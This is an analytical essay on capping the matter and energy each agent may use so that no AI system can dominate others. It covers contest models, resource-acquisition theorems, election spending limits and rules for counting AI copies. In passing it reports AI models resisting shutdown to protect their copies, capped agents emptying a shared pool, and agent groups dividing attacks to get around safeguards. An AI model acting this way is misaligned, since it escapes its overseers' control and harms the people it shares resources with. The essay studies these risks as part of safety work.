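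The attacker could do much better by finding a flaw in the cipher or by using a quantum computer. Omohundro's argument also relies on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed answer is easy to check. A defender needs the stronger assumption that it can produce hard problems whose answers it already knows, using few resources.

The larger difficulty is that complexity does little to protect a machine's body if an attacker knows where it is, though it protects secrets very well and property fairly well. To steal the machine's stored energy, an attacker may need to know exactly how the machine is arranged. Omohundro's slides also mention "energy encryption", presumably a way of storing energy so that only its owner can release it. But an attacker may be able to destroy the machine just by heating the whole area, which doesn't require solving anything.

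Defence by complexity also drains both sides, since each uses up resources on confusing the other and on seeing through the other's tricks. Omohundro called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and saw it as a reason for both to prefer peace. The slides give the example of a predator and a gazelle, which compete for the gazelle's meat but both gain by avoiding useless chases. The waste would hurt agents under an energy cap more, because they couldn't acquire more energy to replace what they lost.

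Hirshleifer's second formula suits conflicts with places to hide. It makes the result depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(r₂ − r₁)))

The constant k measures how much each extra unit matters. Hirshleifer expected this form to apply where there are refuges, where information is poor and where the winner gets tired or distracted. A side that commits nothing still has some chance of winning, or keeps some part of the prize, because even an unopposed victor has to find the spoils and carry them off.

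A cap can now limit the odds by itself, because the best odds, exp(k(c − f)), stay finite even when the floor is zero. With k at 0.2 and a cap of 10, an agent at the cap wins 86% of the time against an agent with one unit and 88% of the time against an agent with none. The floor hardly matters here, though it is essential under Tullock's formula. But shared improvements in efficiency become dangerous, because they widen the absolute difference between two agents while leaving the ratio unchanged. If every unit became ten times as effective, the odds for an agent at the cap against an agent with one unit would rise from 6 to 1 to more than 60 million to 1.

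The two formulas also differ on whether agents will fight. Under Tullock's, peace can't last, because if neither side commits anything, either could take everything by committing a tiny amount. Under the difference formula, peace can be stable, and so can one-sided surrender. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values the prize more commits about 66 units and gets 93% of it, while the other commits none. A cap of 30 units would cut the first side's share to 77%. The other side would still do best to commit nothing, so the cap would help an agent that didn't defend itself.

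### When taking pays better than trading

Contest functions give the result of a fight but don't explain why an agent would start one. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mathematically models Omohundro's claim that agents with almost any goal will acquire resources. The model divides the universe into regions, each with a state. At every step the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. Those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent chooses the plan that leads to the final state it values most.

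An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing there affects how much it values the final state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region, such as building solar panels, that may borrow resources but returns them all and yields extra. They prove that if the extra resources from a region the agent is indifferent to let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

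In a toy model, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy or use one unit to flip a bit, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions have enough 0s to flip, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. Anyone living there loses those bits, even though the agent has nothing against them.

The effect of a cap depends on what it limits. If the agent may hold only c units, the proof no longer applies once it has c, because it cannot hold any extra resources. A cap on the *rate* of energy use does less. The toy agent judges only the final state and has no deadline, so a limit of one unit per step still lets it burn the whole region, but over a longer time. A cap in watts slows the use of a fixed store of fuel, but only property rights or a limit on total use can preserve the store.

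Sunlight is different because it keeps arriving. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, or about 116 watts. They use this figure to argue that a powerful machine wouldn't leave the Earth's surface alone. But an agent capped at one kilowatt could use no more than the light falling on about nine square metres, so it would have no use for a continent of solar panels.

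Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has only one agent, so it can't directly show who would dominate whom, but it implies that an agent will trade only while trading brings it more than taking would. For a machine that is indifferent to people, they think it is reasonable to assume that trading brings more only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Caps on individual machines could keep them from becoming that powerful, provided the machines didn't combine.

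*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an economy that runs entirely on force. It adapts a "jungle" model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which agents are strictly ranked by strength and a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. Taking uses up no resources, and agents cannot form coalitions. Gans adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and lets it use resources to become stronger. If each increase in strength always brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps going until it is stronger than everyone and has taken everything.

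Suppose people all hold equal amounts, and becoming stronger than a fraction y of them uses up 0.4y² of all resources. Without a cap, the AI becomes stronger than everyone (y = 1), takes everything, and is left with 60% after using 40% to gain that strength. Now suppose no agent may hold more than 1% of the total. The AI has no reason to become stronger than it must to reach that limit, so it robs the weakest 1% of people and stops. The cap protects the other 99%, but not the people the AI robs.

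Gans assumes that the slightest advantage in strength wins everything, as it does when m is infinite, and that the weak can't save themselves by combining. These assumptions are about the worst possible for a cap, because under them only equality would make everyone safe.

Gans argues that the AI might refrain from seeking power even without a cap. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power takes an AI specialised in gaining power. The paperclip-making AI would then face the same problem that humans face with it, because its power-seeking assistant would soon be stronger than it and could take its resources. It would therefore never switch the assistant on. Gans acknowledges that this argument fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. That seems quite likely for a capable AI, and a cap would then be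 needed.

### Destruction on a small budget

In all these models, an agent must use its own resources to achieve anything in a conflict, but some destructive acts require almost none. A match releases about a kilojoule, which a resting human body uses in ten seconds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that an average square metre of land carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its plants and other living matter. A square kilometre then holds 10¹⁴ joules, a hundred billion times as much as the match releases. An arsonist supplies only the energy to start a forest fire, and the forest's own energy sustains it. Disease and malicious software likewise spread using their victims' energy.

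Any cap on free energy that lets a person live would also let that person light a match, which can burn down a forest. Being able to destroy a forest isn't the same as being able to rule the people who live in it, but an agent that can credibly threaten to burn it down has power over all of them. A limit on matter has a similar gap, because a kilogram of plutonium counts the same as a kilogram of sand.

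The cap could count all the free energy an agent releases, including energy stored in other people's property. An arsonist would then far exceed it. But the excess would show up only after the fire had started, so this rule could justify a punishment but couldn't prevent the act.

Caps must be combined with bans on specific acts and materials. Bans alone couldn't stop Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot, but with a cap the list of bans can be much shorter, because it only has to cover acts that do great damage on a small resource budget. The cap prevents harms that need a large budget, such as conquest by an army of machines. The weakness of this approach is that the list must keep growing as technology improves. An act that needs a megawatt today may need a kilowatt in a few years, and someone has to notice before an attacker does.

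### Spending limits in Brazilian elections

No society has capped the matter and free energy its members may use, but many countries cap what candidates may spend on an election. A 2015 Brazilian law created something close to an experiment. It limited candidates for mayor to 100,000 reais or 70% of the most any candidate in the municipality had spent in 2012, whichever was greater. The two limits were equal where that 2012 maximum was about 142,857 reais. Because officials adjusted the limits differently for inflation, municipalities just below that figure had a cap of 108,039 reais, and those just above it had a cap of about 133,700.

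Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, compared municipalities on either side of the line. These places had been very similar before the law, so differences in the 2016 elections probably came from the cap. Under the lower cap, about 9% more candidates ran, and they were less wealthy on average. Sitting mayors who were eligible to run again were 11 percentage points less likely to win another term, a large effect given that only 23% of them did so under the lower cap. The higher cap mainly helped incumbents, who spent about 10,300 reais more under it, while their challengers' total spending barely changed.

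To explain these results, Avis and colleagues used a contest function with m equal to 1 and a separate effectiveness coefficient for each candidate. They estimated that incumbents tend to get more votes than challengers from the same spending, so equal budgets wouldn't have meant equal chances. Even so, in their simulations, lowering the cap from 100,000 to 50,000 reais reduced the average incumbent's vote share by 6 percentage points, or by 3 if no new candidates could enter. At 25,000 reais the reduction was 14 points, and new candidates accounted for more than half of it.

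The mathematics behind this is fairly general. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues prove in their *Online Appendix for "Money and Politics"* that raising a cap lowers the chances of winning for everyone who spends less than the cap and raises the combined chances of those who spend up to it. Raising the cap also discourages weaker candidates from entering. A tight cap therefore attracts more contestants, which is usually welcome in an election, but in a violent conflict the same effect would make fighting worthwhile for more agents.

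Candidates also shifted to Facebook, which the law didn't limit. Under the lower cap they were 6 percentage points more likely to have a Facebook page, compared with an average of about 35%, and they posted more. Avis and colleagues found no sign of a similar shift to gifts in kind or spending by parties. Agents under a physical cap would have the same reason to turn to persuasion and other kinds of influence that need few resources.

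British elections show a similar pattern over a much longer period. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020) covers more than 70,000 candidates for the House of Commons between 1885 and 2019 and compares constituencies where reforms changed the spending limit with those where they did not. Where the limit rose, fewer candidates ran, elections became less competitive and incumbents' advantages grew.

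American evidence points the other way. *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections* (2011) finds that in state high court elections from 1990 to 2004, extra spending kept helping challengers after it had mostly stopped helping incumbents. It concludes that limits protect incumbents. This is plausible where unknown challengers have to spend heavily to become known. A cap helps weaker agents if it mainly restricts stronger ones, but it can hurt weaker agents that need a burst of spending to catch up.

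The Brazilian study is good evidence that a cap can weaken those who already hold power, even when it restricts only one resource and leaves their other advantages intact. It is much weaker evidence about a society of machines. The two caps differed by only about a quarter, and they covered spending on a single campaign, not everything a candidate owned. Voters decided the result, courts outside the contest could punish cheating, and no candidate could use a victory to seize the others' funds. The published version of *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) also found that stricter limits brought no significant short-run improvement in education or health.

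## Who counts as one agent

A cap of C on each agent depends on a rule for counting agents, because an AI system can copy itself. Brazil's campaign spending limits didn't need such a rule, since each candidate is one person with one campaign. Suppose an agent copies itself until there are k agents, all with the same goals. Its lineage (the agent together with all its copies and the agents it has created) then controls kC in total, although no member exceeds the cap. Under a contest function with m = 2, ten copies acting together would be favored 100 to 1 over a single outsider with the same cap.

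Drexler's tabletop factory shows how quickly this could happen. The 13-kilowatt cap limits an owner to ten factories only if they all count against the owner's budget. If each factory contains the AI that runs it, and the law gives every new AI its own budget, the cap no longer stops the factories from doubling every hour. Forty doublings would take less than two days and produce about 10¹² factories, which would weigh about a billion tonnes and use around 70 times as much power as humanity does today. The acetone they are made from would run out sooner, because the world's yearly production of about seven million tonnes is enough for only about 32 doublings.

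In his 2007 talk, Omohundro listed "rampant reproduction" among the dangers of the new technologies, with everybody making a million copies of themselves and using up all the resources. He thought some limit on offspring would be necessary to protect the quality of their lives, not to prevent domination, and he admitted that the idea was controversial.

### Four ways to count

Physical facts alone don't determine how many agents there are. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulates 16 AI providers and 16 exact copies of their planning software serving eight customers under three rules. The rules treated each copy as a new supplier, as extra capacity that the original supplier licensed out, or as a successor that shared some of the original's duties. The software did identical work each time, down to its routes and finish times, but the number of economic participants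 was 40, 24 and 40 respectively. If every participant had one budget, the providers and their copies would have 32 budgets when copies counted as suppliers and only 16 when they counted as capacity. The simulation shows that such rules can run, but it doesn't test what incentives they create.

A society with a cap could choose among at least four counting rules:

| One budget for each | What the rule stops | What inspectors must find out | Whom it treats unfairly |
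|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Growth of a single copy, but not copying | Which programs are running, and where | Humans and others that can't copy themselves |
| Lineage | Gaining budgets by copying | Who created whom | Descendants that have become rivals |
| Owner | Gaining budgets by buying machines or founding subsidiaries | Who really owns each machine and company | AI systems whose owner has many others |
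| Set of shared goals | Every kind of coordinated growth | What each agent wants | People who merely agree with each other |

A rule that counts agents with shared goals as one agent best fits the purpose of a cap, because those agents can combine their budgets in a conflict. But nobody can reliably check an agent's goals, and taken literally, the rule would make all the supporters of a football club share one budget.

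Lineages are easier to trace, but someone has to decide where each one starts. If a lineage starts with the company that trained a model, millions of customers' assistants have to share one budget with that company. Starting it with each customer's assistant instead would let the company create a million lineages by inventing a million customers. Applied to human children, the lineage rule would make a family of nine live on one person's budget, which few people would want. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively suggest that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction from otherwise equivalent biological minds, because digital minds can be copied so much more easily. A society could reasonably apply the lineage rule to copies but not to children.

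Ownership is the most familiar basis for counting agents, but it doesn't cover an AI that nobody owns. The most workable approach is probably to count all copies from one lineage as one agent, and to count machines and companies as part of whoever owns them, since both rules can be applied using records, without examining what any agent thinks.

### Splitting the budget at each copying

If each agent must split its budget with any copy it makes, the total budget of a lineage stays constant. An agent that starts with budget b becomes 2ⁿ agents with b/2ⁿ each after n rounds of equal splitting.

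Software engineers already use similar rules for AI agents that start helpers. *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which a parent agent lends its child "fuel" from its own supply. The system refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining supply, and the fuel returns to the parent when the child's work ends. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds that checking the balance and deducting the loan must happen as a single step. Otherwise, a parent with ten units left could promise the same ten to two children.

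A limit on each helper doesn't limit what they use together. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that one existing protocol puts a spending ceiling on each credential but keeps no running total. A parent with a $100 ceiling could give ten children a $100 ceiling each, and together they could spend $1,000 unless another part of the system added up their spending.

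An agent might also try to escape its spending record by splitting into new agents and disappearing. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) prevents this by replacing the parent with children whose budgets can't total more than the parent had left, and by keeping a record of everything the parent spent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) adds that copying memory doesn't copy authority, so a copy isn't entitled to a large budget just because it remembers having one.

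Splitting removes the material gain from copying, but agents may still want copies, and each descendant's share then shrinks. Hanson (1994) described where this could lead in an essay for the magazine *Extropy* about "uploads", computer models of individual human brains that behave like the originals. Suppose an upload who works as a contract lawyer is willing to be copied as long as the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages, so she doesn't have to give it anything. If nothing stops her, she keeps making copies until wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest she will accept. Just a few such uploads could push down wages for everyone in the trade, including humans.

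Over many rounds of copying, selection would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard. But Hanson doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because uploads who copy themselves wildly would multiply at first and later lose out to lineages that invest in skills for a better long-term return. He expects selection to eliminate only the "frills" that don't make an upload more productive.

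Under a splitting rule, however, new copies couldn't bring their lineage any more matter or energy unless they could buy other agents' allowances. A lineage that copied itself often would therefore have less for each member and wouldn't outgrow its neighbours. How far each member's share could fall depends on how little a mind can run on. Hanson estimated that an upload with a body seven millimetres tall could think about 260 times as fast as a human on 16 watts. A one-kilowatt budget would support 62 such uploads, which together would experience about 16,000 subjective years per calendar year.

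### Limits on offspring

A floor restores the incentive to copy. Suppose the cap is 10 units, the floor is 1 unit, and every new copy is entitled to the floor. A lineage that starts with 10 units can support ten members on its own. If it grows to 1,000 members, it can claim another 990 units from everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman make the same point about a universal basic income, which they think would require limits on digital reproduction almost immediately.

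The simplest remedy is to allow a copy only if the parent can give it at least the floor, f, and keep at least f for itself. A lineage that starts with resources c can then never have more than c/f members. The rule also addresses Omohundro's concern about the offspring's quality of life, provided the floor is high enough to live on.

Bostrom and Shulman give other reasons to regulate copying. If someone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, a society has to either restrict this or give up one person, one vote. Companies and states that create minds may also lack the sympathy that parents usually feel for their children, and one unusually compliant mind could agree to be copied into a vast exploited underclass. They suggest that a society might limit the political power of illegally produced copies to discourage their production. This seems hard on the copies, who didn't choose to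 exist.

Hanson opposed bans on copying because he expected some people to copy themselves in secret and some country to allow it eventually. He thought governments would do better to tax copies and compensate those who lose out because of them. A tax would slow copying, but it wouldn't limit a lineage's total resources, so it can't replace a splitting rule. Hanson also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads, or laws that treated them as property, could provoke the violence they were meant to prevent.

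Rules that count a lineage of copies as one agent are unfair to copies that no longer get along. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He mentioned making every copy responsible for the crimes of any one of them, and thought families could insure themselves against the fines. Insurance would work less well for a shared energy budget, because once a copy's relatives have used up the family's allowance, the copy can't legally get more energy, however much the insurer pays. Giving each copy its own share avoids this problem.

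### A company run by AIs

Splitting one allowance among related agents works only if someone can tell which agents belong together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as a legal problem. In its hypothetical example, a Claude assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home network and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many actors there were or which one was to blame.

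Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action by an AI to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identity. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. In their example of twins, Anna and Betty, punishing Anna for what Betty does won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about Anna. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both. By the same reasoning, a cap should give the twins separate budgets if they are indifferent to each other, and a single shared budget if either one's success fully satisfies both.

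It is much harder to tell which case applies to AIs. They work in swarms, sometimes across several companies' models, and may exist for only a few minutes. Developers can gradually replace every part of an agent, and a copy may or may not include the original's memories. Outsiders also have to infer goals from behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which Palisade Research told AI models that shutting down their computer would destroy their only copy. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more, which suggests that at least some of them care about their copies.

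Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which identified humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate that others could check against a public registry, so nobody would need to read an AI's mind. The law would recognise only the A-corp, not the individual AIs inside it. Arbel and colleagues think governments will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for AIs that act in public.

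Control of resources is supposed to make this legal shell a real unit. An AI can't run without computing power, which the A-corp owns. The AI with the master key can give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. If it gives full control to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend everything, and the original keyholder has no legal remedy. The keyholder therefore has a strong reason to share full control only with AIs it is confident share its goals. An assistant that wants to book a flight to Istanbul might let one that prefers Copenhagen compare taxi prices, but it wouldn't give that assistant the master key.

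Some keyholders will misjudge this, and their A-corps will waste their assets on internal fights and run out of computing power. The survivors will therefore tend to be those that behave like single agents. Copying also reduces the original's assets, because a new copy gets only what the original gives it. Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen model copy without computing power to "DNA in a test tube". Dividing assets this way has much the same effect as budget splitting, but no official has to do the dividing.

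Arbel and colleagues don't expect AIs to set up countless A-corps, because each one costs money to register and fund, and because splitting a business makes it harder to run. They note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This argument is purely theoretical so far, and a cap would weaken it. If each A-corp had its own cap, each new one could use another full budget of matter and free energy, which could easily be worth more than the cost of registering it.

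The society would have to add up the budgets of A-corps under common control. The proposed registry would help, since it lists owners and the keys that managers use. Checking owners alone wouldn't be enough, because an A-corp may give its keys to another A-corp, and one group of AIs could run a hundred A-corps with a hundred different owners. The society would have to group A-corps by who holds their master keys when it applies the cap.

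*How to Count AIs* mentions that voters might tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness, but it doesn't propose a cap on matter or energy. A cap might help answer one objection the paper considers, that an A-corp could behave well until it was strong enough to turn on humans. Arbel and colleagues reply that other A-corps would benefit from the legal order and act together to defend it. Their reply is much more plausible if no A-corp has outgrown all the others.

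### Alliances and mergers

Unrelated agents can also pool their resources. Banning this would take away small agents' best defence against a large one and end most big projects. A large chip factory uses around 100 megawatts, as much as 10,000 agents could use together if each were capped at 10 kilowatts.

An alliance that always acts as one is effectively a single agent. Whether a group that pools its resources counts as one agent depends on who controls them. Suppose each agent is capped at 10 kilowatts, and 100 agents contribute their full share to a factory. If the manager can switch all that power to making weapons, the manager commands 100 times the cap. The manager has much less power over anyone if the factory can only make chips and each member can withdraw its share at short notice.

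A society could therefore allow pooling and limit joint control. For each agent i, the rule would be

b_i + Σ_j d_ij ≤ C

Here b_i is agent i's own budget, and d_ij is the part of agent j's budget that i can redirect without j's consent. Regulators apply a similar idea under European merger law when they check whether one company has gained "decisive influence" over another, which can happen without majority ownership. The rule would apply to companies and their managers, since both are agents.

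If the factory's 100 members decide by simple majority, 51 who always vote together also direct the power of the other 49, so changing the factory's purpose should require a much larger majority. The right to leave protects a member's energy better than its matter. A member can stop supplying power within seconds, but it can't easily take back its share of a building.

The right to leave means little for copies of an AI whose goals make no reference to itself. Bostrom and Shulman point out that such copies all have the same motivations. None of them would ever want to leave, so the lineage rule has to cover them. Unrelated agents could become almost as united by using "treaty bots", Bostrom and Shulman's term for AI systems built to enforce an agreement. A society could refuse to recognise any permanent transfer of control over a budget, but this would also rule out some useful treaties.

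Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to make coordination much easier, and they name campaign finance laws among the institutions that rely on people coordinating poorly and so may need revision. The Brazilian spending limits are laws of this kind, and they might have had much less effect if a hundred candidates could have run as one. Better coordination could help cartels resist regulation, but it could also help governments regulate them, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

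A cap also discourages agents from merging openly. Two agents at the cap that became one mind would have to give up half their combined budget, so they would do better to stay formally separate and act together. The protocol in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* doesn't merge agents automatically, and combining their authority requires a separate arrangement. A society could likewise require permission for mergers and give the merged agent time to reduce its holdings, so that agents had less reason to hide a merger.

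### Limited agents that are strong together

A group can be dangerous even if none of its members controls the others. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that developers should build AI systems from many deliberately limited agents instead of one general agent. They would limit each agent's data, tools, permissions and computing budget. Although their proposal is for designing AI systems, not for capping every member of a society, it similarly aims to prevent any one part from dictating to the rest.

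Hyland and colleagues warn that a team of limited agents can do harmful things that no member can do alone, just as it can do useful ones. Organised groups may be able to break into computer systems that no single agent could, or get around safeguards by dividing an attack into smaller tasks. An inspector who checked only individual budgets and abilities could miss this, so Hyland and colleagues want to test whole groups as well as their members.

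A coordinator that assigns work to other agents, with access to all the information and authority over all the tools, would bring back the concentrated power that the design was meant to avoid, even if its own budget was small. The proposed safeguards are to give coordinators narrow tasks and have several independent ones check each other. These measures make it harder for one agent to take over a group, but they don't stop a group whose members share a harmful goal.

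The safety of large groups also depends on their members making different mistakes. Hyland and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. Suppose 101 agents vote on whether a fast-growing neighbour is dangerous, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 run the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. An alliance meant to restrain a large agent could fail to notice the threat even if it had plenty of resources. A society could limit the share of its budget used by agents running any one model, but models from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

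## Setting and dividing the budgets

Once a society has settled who counts as one agent, it has to decide how many kilograms and watts each agent may have, whether everyone gets the same amount, and what an agent may do with an allowance it doesn't need. Allowances do the most good when they go to the agents that can use them best, but transferring them can recreate the large agent that the cap was meant to prevent.

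### The capped agent's problem

An agent under a cap looks for the plan that best serves its goals among the plans its budget allows. Let V measure how well things turn out by the agent's own standard, m(t) the matter it holds at time t, and e(t) the free energy it uses per second. The agent's problem is then to

maximise the expected value of V, subject to m(t) ≤ M and e(t) ≤ E at all times

where M is the cap on matter in kilograms and E is the cap on energy use in watts. Call the best expected value it can reach W(M, E). The *shadow price* of energy is how much W would rise if the agent could use one more watt, and the shadow price of matter is how much W would rise if it could hold one more kilogram:

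λ_E = ∂W/∂E and λ_M = ∂W/∂M

The shadow price of a resource is zero if the agent has no use for more of it. For an agent that only wants to run Drexler's tiny mechanical processors, the shadow price of matter would be zero under almost any cap.

Suppose 100 agents may each use one kilowatt, and an agent that uses e kilowatts earns a√e dollars a day, where a is 10 for one gifted inventor and 1 for everyone else. The shadow price of energy is a/(2√e), so at the margin a kilowatt is worth $5 a day to the inventor and 50 cents a day to any other agent. If a neighbour rents the inventor a little energy at $2 a day per kilowatt, both are better off. For small trades, their combined gain per kilowatt is the gap between their shadow prices, $4.50 a day.

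The inventor would also gain about $5 a day by exceeding the cap by one kilowatt. If inspectors catch 5% of violations, the fine must exceed $100 per kilowatt per day to make cheating unprofitable. Better software can increase the incentive to cheat. If efficiency rises sixfold, the inventor gets as much from e kilowatts as from 6e before, and the shadow price rises by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, though nobody's budget has changed. This effect depends on how quickly extra energy loses its value. If earnings grew with the logarithm of e instead of the square root, better software wouldn't change the shadow price.

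Measuring shadow prices in dollars makes agents comparable, but a dollar matters less to a rich agent, so it will pay more for the same benefit. A high bid for energy may therefore reflect wealth rather than a good use. It may also reflect bad planning. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives each language model six problems and one budget for all of them. When the budget was moderately tight and the models had no tools, three of the six models tested would have done better by splitting the budget equally among the problems than they did with their own allocation. An agent that allocates this poorly can run short of energy and bid high for more, mainly because it wastes what it has.

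### Scarcity and limits on holdings

An agent may be unable to get a resource because there isn't enough to go round, or because the agent already has as much as it may hold. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, put both limits into one model. In simplified form, let x_i(o) be 1 if agent i receives resource o and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Σ_o κ(o) x_i(o) ≤ K_i for each agent i

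Σ_i x_i(o) ≤ R(o) for each resource o

R(o) is the number of units of the resource that exist, κ(o) is how much of an agent's capacity one unit takes up, and K_i is agent i's total capacity. If κ(o) is the mass of an object and K_i is M, the first line is a cap on matter. Dolgov and Durfee, however, use capacities to represent an agent's own limitations, such as money or staff, and they aim to get the most total value out of the resources rather than to keep any agent from dominating.

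Their running example is a delivery company that can acquire a truck, a forklift and a mechanic, which take up 2, 3 and 4 units of capacity. Its limit is 8, so it can have any two but not all three. If the truck works, the company does best with the truck and the forklift, which let it deliver appliances. If the truck starts out broken, the company does best with the truck and the mechanic, and delivers furniture. The same cap can therefore lead similar agents to different holdings, and a society that limits total mass doesn't have to decide which objects each agent needs.

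Suppose there are two such companies with working trucks, and only one forklift. With just a truck, either company can expect to earn 50. With the forklift as well, the first can expect 95.3, and the second can expect 112.4 because it gets more for delivering appliances. Total value is highest if the second company gets the forklift. Dolgov and Durfee use a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction to find this allocation. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces what the others can earn, so the second company pays 45.3, which is what the forklift would have added to the first company's expected earnings. Under this rule, neither company can gain by lying about its plans.

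The auction enforces the first constraint, so no agent can buy more than its capacity allows, however much it offers. A society could use the same design for allowances and let agents bid for any amount up to a fixed ceiling. Computation needn't be an obstacle, since Dolgov and Durfee's method took minutes on problems for which a simpler auction would have to consider up to 2¹⁰⁰ bundles of resources. But the guarantee of honest bidding applies to agents that bid separately, and it fails if one agent can bid under several names.

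Dolgov and Durfee also contrast limits on what an agent holds with limits on what it can expect to use. If an agent's plan might require a forklift, the agent must have one, however unlikely the need. A limit on expected use instead weights each action's use by its probability. Such limits are much easier to compute with, but they would be dangerous as caps on energy. A plan with a 1% chance of using 100 kilowatts, and otherwise using none, has an expected use of one kilowatt, so an agent could comply with the rule while taking a small chance on a sudden attack. The cap therefore has to hold in every outcome, not just on average.

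### Absolute or relative, equal or unequal

An absolute cap, set as a fixed number of watts, is easy to understand but can become far too low as the energy supply grows. Humanity today uses a little over two kilowatts per person on average. If people learned to use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, an equal share would be about a megawatt. A cap of 10 kilowatts would then leave about 99% of that energy unused, unless the number of agents grew a hundredfold.

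A relative cap limits each agent to a share of the total. An agent's allowance rises automatically with supply, but it also shrinks in a shortage, perhaps below what the agent needs to keep running. The share has to be of the energy available, not the energy in use. If ten agents could each use at most 5% of the energy in use, none of them could lawfully use any, because their shares would add up to only half of the total.

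Which kind of limit protects weaker agents better depends on how conflicts work. Suppose supply grows fivefold, and the society raises the cap from 10 units to 50 and the floor from 1 to 5. Under Tullock's formula, the odds between an agent at the cap and one at the floor stay the same, as they do with shared gains in efficiency. But under Hirshleifer's difference formula with k at 0.2, they rise from 6:1 to about 8,000:1. A society that doesn't know which formula applies could tie the cap to a multiple of the floor and also limit the gap in watts. This would give up some useful energy but protect weaker agents under either formula.

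Equal caps are the simplest to defend, but agents' needs differ. A hospital uses more energy than a bookkeeping program, and someone who lives in the Arctic has to heat a house. If the society grants larger budgets to agents with larger needs, everyone has a reason to exaggerate, and the officials who judge needs become powerful. Larger budgets also make their holders more likely to win any conflict.

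*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports the closest test of exempting one agent from a cap. Four copies of a language model share a pool worth $120. Each can take up to $30 a round, and whatever is left doubles, up to the original $120. In one version, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 cap. In another, a "king" also moves last but can take everything that remains. On average across six models, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of runs among equals, 47% with a boss and 23% with a king.

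Removing the cap therefore halved the survival rate, but the whole difference between boss and king came from two models. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to 0% and Llama 3.3's from 40% to 0%, with only five runs in each case. GPT-4o's pool survived every run even with a king, who mostly held back until the last round. Moving last did about as much damage as removing the cap, so equal budgets don't make agents equal if one can see what the others do before it acts. The cap was also far too loose to protect the pool, since four agents taking $30 each would empty it in one round.

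### Saving unused energy

If agents can save unused allowances without limit, a patient one can become dangerous. An agent with a one-kilowatt cap that uses half its allowance for ten years saves 43,800 kilowatt-hours. If it may spend them whenever it likes, it can run at more than 1,800 times its cap for a day.

If agents lose whatever they haven't used by the end of each period, this danger disappears, but they have no reason to economise. On the last day, an agent may as well use its leftover energy on something nearly worthless, since it would otherwise lose it. It also can't save up for a hard winter or a large project.

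A society could let savings shrink over time and limit how fast agents spend them. If a balance loses 10% a month, an agent that saves a steady amount can never have more than ten months' worth of deposits. An agent that may never use more than twice its normal cap can get through a cold spell but can't launch a surprise attack at 1,800 times the usual power. Agents could also save in a common reserve, which covers emergencies without giving any single agent a stockpile, though someone has to decide who may draw on it.

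### Trade in allowances

If the inventor and the 99 neighbours can trade freely, the inventor buys energy until everyone's shadow price is the same. The inventor then has about 50 of the 100 kilowatts, and each neighbour has about half a kilowatt. Total earnings rise from $109 to $141 a day, and everyone gains. But trade has completely undone the cap in this example, because the inventor has gone from 1% of the energy to about half and could now fight all the others combined on equal terms.

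A ceiling on what any agent may hold after trading keeps some of the gain:

| Most that one agent may use | Total earnings per day | Inventor's chance against the other 99 united (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW (no trade) | $109 | 0.01% |
| 5 kW | $119 | 0.3% |
| 10 kW | $126 | 1% |
| 25 kW | $136 | 10% |
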